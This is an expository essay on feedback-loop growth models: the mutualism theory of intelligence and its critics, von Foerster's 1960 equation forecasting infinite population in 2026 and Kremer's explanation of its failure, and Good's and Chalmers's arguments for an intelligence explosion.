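*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed that mental abilities may be correlated without sharing a single cause. It compares the mind to a lake. If lakes with clear water also tend to have more kinds of fish and healthier plants, there need not be a single ingredient of lake quality, because the water, fish and plants could be affecting one another. Mental abilities may do the same. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory.

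Their *mutualism* model adapts an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability and aᵢ sets how quickly it develops. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, which might depend on the size or speed of the relevant brain systems. The sum runs over all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives. With two abilities that help each other equally,

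x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂)/(1 − M²), and x₂ has the same form with the limits swapped. If the limits are 10 and 6 and M = 0.2, the abilities settle at 11.2/0.96 ≈ 11.7 and 8/0.96 ≈ 8.3.

Now suppose that the limits vary from person to person. They vary equally, with variance σ², and a person's limit for one ability says nothing about the limit for the other. Each ability still depends on both limits, so the final scores go together. Their covariance is 2Mσ²/(1 − M²)², and each has a variance of (1 + M²)σ²/(1 − M²)². Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation:

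2M/(1 + M²) = 0.4/1.04 ≈ 0.38

The scores correlate even though no common cause makes some people better at both. One person may have limits of 10 and 6, and another 6 and 10. Both end up with a total of 20, so they would score the same on a test of general ability, but for different reasons.

The loop settles only if M is below 1. When the two abilities have equal levels, limits and growth rates, the equation becomes

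dx/dt = ax + a(M − 1)x²/K

When M is below 1, the x² term is negative and growth levels off. When M equals 1, growth is exponential. When M is above 1, the x² term is positive and x becomes infinite in a finite time. The ecologist Robert May called this sort of growth an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Children's abilities level off, so the model needs either M below 1 or some further limit on growth.

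When there are more abilities, weaker links are enough to make scores correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on those abilities were unrelated to each other, and the strength of every link, M, was set at 0.05. The final scores correlated at about 0.5, and a model with a single g factor fitted them well. The correlations stayed positive even when a few links were harmful.

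The mutualism model also explains why babies' test scores predict adult ability so poorly. In a study published in 1949, performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18. In the model, early scores depend on where each ability starts and how fast it develops, and neither affects where it settles. This is weaker support for mutualism than it seems, because the simulated version with a common factor uses the same growth equation and gives the same result.

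The age at which tests begin to correlate is harder for the model to fit. Van der Maas and colleagues think the safest reading of the mixed evidence is that g emerges during a short early period and then stays about equally strong. They reproduce this by raising M from 0.05 to 0.065. But with 16 equally linked abilities, scores grow without limit once M reaches 1/15, or about 0.067. At 0.065, by their own formula for the final scores, abilities settle at 40 times the level each would reach alone and correlate at about 0.99. Real tests correlate far less, so this version fits the timing but not the correlations the model was built to explain. Unequal links might avoid the problem.

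### Tests that share components

Godfrey Thomson proposed an older alternative to g. He argued that each test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated mental processes, which he called bonds. On his account, two tests correlate because their samples overlap, and no growth or feedback is needed. If each score is the sum of 13 independent, equally variable bonds and the tests share 5 of them, the correlation is 5/13, or about 0.38.

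Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who defended g, raised three objections to the theory that tests correlate because they sample shared bonds. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although they should sample few bonds. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate more strongly than tests that seem alike, such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards. And brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing widely shared bonds should harm many abilities.

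Mutualism accounts better for the effects of brain damage. An ability may depend on another while it develops but not afterwards. For instance, people need short-term memory to learn many skills, but not to use them once they have become automatic. Memory damage after that point could leave those skills intact, even though short-term memory and those skills are correlated across the population.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) defend *process overlap theory*, a more specific successor to Thomson's idea. According to this theory, test questions draw on general processes, mainly those that control attention, and on processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. No single process is needed for every question, so there is no general ability. As *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) explains, strength in one general process cannot make up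 for weakness in another. A person who cannot keep track of a puzzle's goal will fail the puzzle however good they are at ignoring distractions. The general processes therefore act as bottlenecks, limiting performance on many different tests.

The theory has some experimental support. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports that people scored lower on a difficult reasoning test when a second task occupied their control of attention, but not when it occupied only their memory for sounds or for visual patterns. The experiment directly manipulated one of the theory's proposed parts, which would be hard to do for g or mutualism. It shows that reasoning tests depend on the control of attention, which a defender of g could accept, but not that shared attention processes produce the correlations among all the other tests.

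### Why correlations alone cannot decide

All three kinds of account can produce the same correlation between two tests, but they make different predictions about what happens to the second score if someone improves at the first test.

| Account | Settings that give a correlation of 0.38 | Effect on the second score |
|---|---|---|
| One common factor | each test correlates with g at 0.62 | none, unless g itself improves |
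| Shared components | 13 processes per test, 5 of them shared | some, if a shared process improves |
| Mutualism | M = 0.2 | a fifth of any lasting gain in the first ability |

When all the links between abilities are equal, the mutualism model implies the same pattern of correlations as a model with one factor and equal loadings, so adding more tests or more test-takers cannot distinguish the two models. Some other arrangements of links, such as a circle in which each ability helps its neighbours, match no factor model. Correlations can therefore rule out particular versions of a theory, but each theory has many versions.

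A strong correlation between one ability and g is also ambiguous. In the mutualism model, it can arise because the ability helps many others or because many others help it. Training the ability should improve many others in the first case but few in the second. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to follow people as their abilities change, or change the abilities themselves.

### Following people as they develop

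*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took tests of vocabulary and abstract pattern puzzles. Of these, 566 took the tests again about a year and a half later. The paper's model predicts each person's change on one test from their earlier scores on both. The effect of the other test's score on that change is called the *coupling*. If g drives development, no direct coupling is needed. Investment theory, a rival theory in which people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, requires coupling only from reasoning to vocabulary, while mutualism requires it in both directions.

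The mutualism model fitted best by a wide margin. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a standardised coupling of 0.203), and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary (0.144). The similarity between 0.203 and the M of 0.2 in the worked example is a coincidence, since 0.203 is an effect on gains over eighteen months and M is a link between final levels. Average scores rose only slightly, from 29.0 to 29.6 in reasoning and from 58.6 to 59.0 in vocabulary, so there was little growth to explain.

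The 2017 paper also predicted that coupling would be stronger in younger children, who develop faster. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) checked this with 227 children tested at about ages 6, 7 and 8. The coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was 0.33 over the first year and 0.45 over the second, and from reasoning to vocabulary it was 0.22 and 0.28. All four were higher than in the older group, but only the two from vocabulary to reasoning were clearly higher. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (2022) followed children with and without language disorders from age 7 to 13 and found couplings between 0.13 and 0.28.

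The most damaging criticism concerns *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, illustrate it with darts. If a professional and a beginner get the same mediocre score in one round, the professional has probably had a bad round and will probably improve more in the next, though neither has become a better player. Similarly, among people with equal reasoning scores, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have scored below their usual level on the reasoning test.

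If vocabulary and reasoning correlate at 0.374, as they did in the 2017 data, and reasoning scores on the two occasions correlate at 0.7, the model produces a coupling of about 0.17 even when nobody's ability changes. That is not far below the 0.203 that Kievit and colleagues found. When Sorjonen and colleagues re-analysed the 2017 data without holding the earlier reasoning score constant, the effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning fell to −0.022. They also ran the model backwards in time, and the sign of the effect stayed the same, although a real effect should have changed sign.

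The near-zero figure is compatible with mutualism. In the mutualism equation, a high level of reasoning slows its further growth. People with large vocabularies tend to be good reasoners already, so they might gain no more than others even if their vocabulary is helping them. Once everyone's abilities have stopped changing, vocabulary cannot predict any change in reasoning, even though reasoning would be lower without it. But the re-analysis does show that the 2017 results are about what one would expect with no coupling.

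Regression to the mean cannot fully explain the results for the younger children. If it did, the coupling would equal the correlation between the two abilities multiplied by the size of the effect that an earlier score has in reducing later gains on the same test, so it could never be larger than that effect. In the 2019 study it was larger in all four comparisons, for example 0.33 against 0.27 for reasoning in the first year. A larger vocabulary may have helped children gain more in reasoning, but good teaching or a stimulating home could also raise a child's vocabulary first and reasoning later.

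Recent studies have not settled the question. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese primary school pupils three times and concluded that reasoning and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other (as reported by Petrova, 2026, *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence*). Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*) could not obtain the data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. Only the model that Ren and colleagues had used supported their conclusion, and in the simulated data it showed a clear effect in only one direction. A model with no direct effects between the two abilities also fitted well.

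*Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (Fiedler, Barton and Kipman, 2025) tested 1,726 German primary school pupils once a year for four years. Earlier reasoning predicted later mathematics, but the study did not find that the two helped each other. The influence of mathematics on reasoning did grow slightly over time. Mutualism does not require every pair of abilities to help each other, so this result alone does not refute it. The result is still some evidence against it, because school mathematics is a natural place to look for mutual help and the study is much larger than those that found it.

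All these studies use differences between people to infer what happens within a person. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) questions that inference with four studies of Greek-speaking children and adolescents. Differences in g between children were stable but only very weakly related to the processes that drove change within a child. Some of the analyses rely on data generated by a model. Another, which doesn't, followed children through three annual tests and found that those who improved across many abilities in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. This is a problem for the idea that g drives development, and also a reason not to infer how strongly abilities help each other directly from correlations across a population.

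### Training one ability

Training comes closest to the intervention test, and mutualism predicts that training one ability will improve the others. In the simulation with 16 abilities and links of 0.05, a lasting improvement in one ability raises each of the others by a sixth as much. A training programme that raised one ability by one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) should therefore raise each of the others by about 0.17 standard deviations.

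A gain of that size should show up in the combined evidence. *Cognitive Training* (2022) pools 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 people, including children, adults and older adults. The programmes trained working memory or taught music, chess or video games. People improved on tasks similar to the ones they had practised, even compared with groups given a placebo activity. Improvement on dissimilar tasks, known as *far transfer*, was negligible overall, and it disappeared once the analysis adjusted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

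Trials published in 2025 had mostly similar results. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 103 healthy older adults used a brain-training app or did an alternative activity for three months. The app users got better at its games but at nothing else the researchers measured. The German AgeGain study, described in *Cognitive training gain transfer in cognitively healthy aging* (2025), had more encouraging results. After four weeks of reasoning practice, 74 of 180 older adults met the researchers' standard for improvement on a reasoning test that was fairly closely related to the practice but not part of it. Only 19 of the 74 still met it three months later.

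Defenders of mutualism can reply that a few weeks of practice teaches people a task without improving the underlying ability, or that abilities help one another mainly in early childhood. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. The training studies count against the simple version of mutualism, in which the links between abilities are equally strong and last throughout life, but they don't refute the theory.

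Process overlap theory also has some trouble here. In the pilot study in *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children* (2025), children who practised updating their working memory and ignoring distractions improved on other tests of those same skills. Transfer depended on shared components, as the theory would suggest. But the children's fluid reasoning did not improve, even though the theory holds that these skills limit it. A common factor that practice cannot change fits these results most easily, though this explanation is also the least specific about the cause.

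### A loop through the environment

William Dickens and James Flynn proposed in 2001 that some of the feedback is between a person and their environment. A child who reads slightly better than others may enjoy books more, join a more advanced class and make friends who read, all of which improve the child's reading further. Similarly, in youth sport, the oldest children in a year group have an early advantage that can get them more coaching.

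Dickens and Flynn wanted to resolve a paradox. Twin studies attribute between half and four fifths of the differences in test scores to genes, yet average scores rose by roughly one standard deviation per generation, far too fast for genetic change. If genes account for three quarters of the differences and environments act separately from genes, improving a person's environment by one standard deviation raises their score by only half a standard deviation. To explain the rise, the average environment would have to improve by two standard deviations in a generation, which would make a typical person's environment today better than that of about 98 per cent of people a generation earlier.

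A feedback loop removes the need for such a large change. In a simple version, a person's score, measured in IQ points from the average, is the sum of an initial advantage and an effect of the environment. If the environmental effect is three quarters of the score, a genetic advantage of 3 points grows to 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. Identical twins raised apart would both end up near 12, and a twin study would attribute all 12 points to their genes, although 9 came through the environment. An outside improvement of only 3.75 points would raise everyone by 15 points, one standard deviation on the IQ scale. As in mutualism, the loop settles only because each round adds less than the one before.

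Some evidence suggests that people's environments reflect their genes. A 1992 adoption study cited by van der Maas and colleagues estimated the heritability of a standard rating of children's home environments at 40 per cent. But this estimate does not show how strongly those environments raise test scores, which determines the size of the multiplier.

David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers objected in 2002 that, under the model, the spread of scores should grow along with the average. In the simple version above, whether the spread grows depends on what changed. An outside improvement that reaches everyone equally adds 15 points to every score and does not change the spread. If the loop became stronger, so that the environment contributed 80 per cent of the score instead of 75, every initial advantage would be multiplied by five instead of four, and the spread would grow by a quarter. The objection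 therefore counts against explanations in which people became better at finding environments to suit them, and much less against explanations based on better schooling for all.

A single multiplier for overall IQ also cannot explain why different abilities rose by different amounts, or why the correlations between them have changed. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports that correlations between tests have weakened over the past 20 years in representative samples of Austrians. In the study's own sample of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, tested between 1992 and 2016, scores rose on 11 of 12 subtests and the correlations did not weaken, but these people had all passed strict selection and may not resemble the general population. An extended mutualism model could link particular features of the environment to particular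 abilities. Testing it would require detailed records of children's learning environments, ideally over many years, as Kievit and colleagues point out for environmental multipliers in general.

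## The equation that put infinite world population in November 2026

In the mutualism model, a child's abilities help one another and eventually stop growing, but the human population in 1960 showed no sign of stopping. That November, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an equation in *Science* by which world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The equation fitted almost two thousand years of population estimates and forecast growth well for about three decades before it failed badly.

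### People as a coalition

Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as it gets crowded, because they compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they communicate. Animals that cannot cooperate compete with one another, whereas people can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect playing on one side against nature. A larger coalition should be better at coping with hazards and improving living conditions. The engineers therefore let the growth rate per person (births minus deaths) rise with population size, and estimated the strength of the effect from data.

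Their estimate was p ≈ 2.01 in terms of the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with population N in place of A. At p = 2, a population twice as large adds four times as many people a year, because both the number of people and the growth rate per person have doubled.

This is a claim about collective human ability as well as about a curve, but the data tested only the curve. Nobody had measured how well people communicated in the year 800 or what difference it made. Any other cause that raised the growth rate in step with population would have fitted the data equally well.

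### Deriving the date

With p exactly 2, the equation and its solution are

dN/dt = N²/C and 1/N = (D − t)/C

where t is the year, C is a constant and D is the date of the singularity. One divided by the population falls by the same amount every year, and population becomes infinite when that number reaches zero.

Two population figures are enough to estimate a rough date. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, puts world population at 0.61 billion in 1700 and 3.02 billion in 1960. One divided by these figures is 1.64 and 0.33, a fall of 1.31 in 260 years, or about 0.005 a year. At that rate, the reciprocal would reach zero, and population would become infinite, after another 66 years, in 2026.

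The engineers used 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and did not fix p in advance. They obtained

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The engineers also claimed that the law was stable over time. They calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

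### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

Demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes a baby to develop. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which quotes a report in *Science*. But von Foerster's forecast held up better than Dorn's prediction for the next thirty years.

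The table compares the formula's results with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and with the World Bank figure for 2023 used in Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Each growth rate is the yearly average for the decade starting in the year shown.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth under formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
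| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | – | – |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.06 | – | – |

For the first three decades, the world had more people than the formula implied. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

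The equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the actual rate fell after the 1960s and by the 1980s was well below what the formula required. Population stayed above the forecast only because it had earlier grown faster than the formula predicted. Anyone who checked the total in 1987 would have called the forecast a success, although the relationship behind it no longer held.

In November 2026, the world's population was a little over 8 billion. Goujon (2025) notes in *The demographic future that we do not know about* that about two thirds of the world's people now live in countries where fertility has fallen too low to replace the population. Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

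*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) defends the original paper. Rocha, who discussed it with von Foerster, considers the forecast tongue-in-cheek and thinks its point was that extrapolation fails for systems that regulate themselves. The original paper does end with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the average family to just over two children. But the measures it mentioned were laws and taxes, and it did not suggest that families would shrink on their own as people got richer. Von Foerster probably didn't expect an infinite population, but Cohen is right about what the equation left out.

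### More people, more ideas

Kremer, an economist, replaced the coalition with a more definite mechanism. It starts from the idea that an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a larger population improves technology faster:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

Here A is the level of technology and g is research productivity per person. The other half of the mechanism is Thomas Malthus's claim that technology limits population. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to output than the last. Kremer writes output as AN^α, with α below 1, so income per person is A/N^(1 − α).

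Take α = 2/3, which is close to Kremer's own figure. If technology doubles, income doubles at first. People then have more surviving children, until the population is eight times as large and income is back where it started. A 1 per cent improvement in technology therefore supports about 3 per cent more people, and population grows three times as fast as technology:

dN/dt = 3gN²

This is von Foerster's law with p = 2, but the exponent depends on the assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, p is 5/3. Kremer's estimates from the historical data range from about 1.9 to 2.4, depending on which years he includes and how he weights them. All these values are above 1, so they all lead to a singularity.

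The mechanism also implies that the law should fail once extra output no longer turns into extra people. The derivation assumes that population adjusts instantly to a change in income, which becomes less realistic as technology speeds up. Births eventually lag behind inventions, and income per person begins to rise. This makes population grow even faster at low incomes, but at high incomes fertility falls, for reasons that include longer education and the rising value of parents' time. Once income passes the level at which population grows fastest, better technology makes people richer without a proportional increase in population.

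Kremer published this model in 1993, when population growth had already been slowing for two decades, so it explains the failure of the 1960 equation but did not forecast it. The model also gives no date for the turning point. However, Kremer could draw on separate studies of how families respond to income, so the condition had support other than the slowdown itself.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same combination of growth theory and falling fertility to explain why world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150 years. That steady growth is also evidence against the idea that collective ability kept accelerating after 1970 and population merely stopped being a good measure of it.

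### Regions cut off by the sea

The closest thing to an experiment on whether a larger population speeds up invention happened around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice raised sea levels and cut several regions off from one another. If Kremer is right, the regions with more land, and therefore more people at the start, should have developed faster.

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, with cities and elaborate calendars, had 0.36, and mainland Australia, populated by hunter-gatherers, had 0.026. Tasmania had lost contact with the mainland and lacked the boomerang and stone tools with handles. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would have fallen into this order of technology at random.

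The order of the five regions is good evidence, though five is a very small sample and the regions differed in much besides size. The quantities fit less well. The model reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if population's effect on growth was more than six times as strong as Kremer's historical data suggest. Even then, it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas. Kremer suggests that errors in the ancient figures and differences in the land explain part of the mismatch, but admits that the model may be too simple.

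### One law or several

Yakovenko re-examined the 1960 equation with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, plotting 1/N against time, which would make von Foerster's law a straight line, but no single line fit the data. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, roughly tripling every 3,000 years, and then growth gradually accelerated. Around 1700 the line became about four times steeper and pointed to a singularity in 2030, but the data departed from it after 2000. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also finds that the law fits best in the industrial era, for about 290 years, but dates the departure to about 60 years ago. The earlier date agrees better with the growth rates in the table.

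Charlemagne would therefore have had more trouble predicting the date than the engineers thought. With Kremer's figures, a straight line through the reciprocals of world population in the years 1 and 800 reaches zero in about 3517, some 1,500 years after 2026. Replacing 800 with 1600 gives 2325, about 300 years late, and replacing it with 1800 gives 2219, about 200 years late. The engineers used a better method and different population estimates, but errors this large suggest that C was not constant.

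Kremer's statistical tests give only weak evidence of a break around 1800, and he finds that growth was accelerating well before then. Growth also accelerates in Yakovenko's second period, so the two accounts differ mainly on whether the acceleration changed in strength. A jump in g, research productivity per person, would produce the steeper line in Kremer's model. Such a jump is a natural reading of the Industrial Revolution. If so, even the successful part of the 1960 fit combined periods with different underlying conditions.

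Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. But more people burn more coal, so the proportion would hold even if fuel had done little to raise population. A more serious weakness is his forecast that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The forecast fall is so steep because his formula, borrowed from physics, makes the decline near the peak a mirror image of the rise. Like the model it replaces, the formula is descriptive, and it has no terms for births or deaths.

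### World output and the quality of ancient data

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar growth equation to the world economy. The model adds random shocks, so it produces a range of possible histories rather than a single curve. When fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, it implies that output will almost certainly explode to infinity, with a median date of 2047.

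Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests, and he does not treat 2047 as a forecast to plan around. His conclusion is a much weaker claim than a predicted date, and the evidence supports it better. In his view, an impossible infinity does not by itself invalidate the approach. The infinities disappear if the model also tracks natural resources, and an explosion can then turn into a collapse.

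In the later version, Roodman (2026) reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. Only about a fifth would fall there if the model had the randomness right, so the close fit shows that the historical series is smoother than the model predicts. One possible reason is that scholars filled the gaps in the ancient record with smooth estimates.

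The output data are not independent of the population data either. DeLong (1998) built a world output series from Kremer's population figures and the economic historian Angus Maddison's income estimates, which began only in 1820. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that the population figures Maddison later published for the years before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which was also Kremer's main source. Agreement between studies of population and studies of output is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

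The atlas may be badly wrong for early dates. It gives 7 million people in 4000 BCE, while another estimate that Kremer prints gives 86.5 million. Kremer argues that random errors would hide the link between population and growth, not create it. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. He also finds the link in three other sets of estimates. The ancient data can support the claim that growth accelerated over the long run, but they can't determine the exponent precisely or show that one constant held for millennia.

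### Refuted or only bounded?

The 1960 equation was wrong as a forecast of world population in 2026. Its defenders could reply that a law with a limited range, such as Hooke's, can still explain what happens within that range. The editors of *Science* could hardly have expected a formula that reaches infinity in 2026 to hold until then.

That defence is inadequate because the equation failed decades before the predicted infinity, and knowing that a model must fail before its singularity tells us very little about when it will. Under the formula, the population doubles in about half the time that remains, so the demographers' nine-month limit would not have applied until the middle of 2025, at a population of about 120 billion. But the growth rate departed from the prediction around 1970, when there were fewer than 4 billion people. Yakovenko suggests that growth had to slow once its timescale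 approached a human lifetime. But couples who raise six children triple the population in a generation, so people could have multiplied much faster than they did.

Deriving an equation can sometimes show where it stops being valid. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve as an approximation to another growth equation. The approximation holds only while the feedback is weak, so it fails near the singularity. But the fuller equation gives even faster growth and reaches infinity sooner, so the derivation doesn't explain what stops the growth.

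Kremer's condition identifies what stops the pattern. Where that condition holds, the claim that larger populations grew faster survives the failure of the 2026 prediction, and both the historical data and the isolated regions support it. The 1960 paper stated no such condition, and drawing a boundary wherever the data happened to depart from the curve would protect any equation from refutation.

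World totals could not have revealed the condition before 1960, because most people had been poor for nearly all of the period they covered, but regional figures might have. Kremer's appendix shows Europe's population growing by 0.85 per cent a year from 1875 to 1900, 0.75 per cent from 1900 to 1925 and 0.37 per cent from 1925 to 1950, when India's grew by 1.2 per cent. Two world wars account for part of Europe's slowdown. Still, population growth in one of the richest parts of the world was already slowing as incomes rose, and a demographer who suspected that income affected family size would have known to look there.

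## Good's argument that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion

In Kremer's model of population, a new idea has to raise output, and the extra output has to feed more children, before there are more minds to have ideas. I. J. Good imagined a loop without those steps, in which machines design their own successors. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form, which comes to five steps:

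1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left the fourth step implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) justifies this step in *The Singularity* by arguing that if people designed the first such machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. AI systems already do some of this work. Ord's examples include finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helping to write the code for new AI systems and running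 experiments to improve them.

Good's 1965 paper also contains a theory of the brain that explains memory and meaning by "subassemblies", a modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons work together as units. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. But the five steps of his argument don't depend on this theory. They describe a feedback loop in which design ability produces more design ability, without explaining what first gives a machine that ability.

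### The missing premise

Suppose the best human designers score 10 on some scale of design ability and the first machine scores 11. The table shows four ways the series might continue.

| Gain from one machine to the next | 3rd machine | 10th | 100th | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 11.75 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 11.8 | 12.9 | 15.2 | none |
| always 1 | 13 | 20 | 110 | none |
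| always 10 per cent | 13.3 | 25.9 | 138,000 | none |

Each machine designs a better one in every row, which is all the fourth step requires. But if the gains halve each time, no machine ever scores above 12. Good's conclusion therefore also needs the premise that the gains do not shrink too quickly.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh had argued that diminishing returns might keep a system's total improvement bounded even if it improved itself forever. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose terms shrink but whose total grows without limit. This is correct, but it gives Good's argument little support because the total grows so slowly. With those gains, raising a score from 10 to 20 takes 12,367 machines, or about 237 years at one machine a week. With gains of 1, it takes ten weeks.

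The argument also doesn't specify how long each generation of machines takes to design the next. Ord shows that gains cannot become infinite by a finite date if every round takes the same amount of time, however fast the gains grow, but that even modest gains can if the rounds get short enough. Chalmers quotes an example from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are AIs running on those computers, the same amount of work takes two years, then one year, then six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinity, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

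### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than any human, and AI++ as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

For the first stage, he argues that engineers could simulate a brain, and that evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he expects people to create AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning. Ordinary reproduction also makes human-level minds, but nobody knows how to extend it to make much cleverer ones.

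The step from AI+ to AI++ needs the premise that Good left out. Chalmers calls it the *proportionality thesis*: whenever one system is more intelligent than another, it is also better at designing intelligent systems, by at least the same proportion. If the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, it can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. At that rate, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. Chalmers also considers a series in which the gains fall from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, which levels off about 21 per cent above the human level. The argument only needs the thesis to hold for one kind of system, for enough generations.

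Chalmers gives several reasons to believe it. It would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest possible intelligence. Intelligent designers can sometimes foresee a promising design and go straight to it instead of proceeding by small steps. And the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person, which Chalmers considers relatively small, was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would design nothing important.

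The Turing example is weak. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that it comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is no evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. If so, the example concerns design ability and gives no reason to think that this ability grows in proportion to intelligence.

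The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine has to beat its designer by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection, but the argument still needs the proportionality thesis to show that such machines are possible. Chalmers thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

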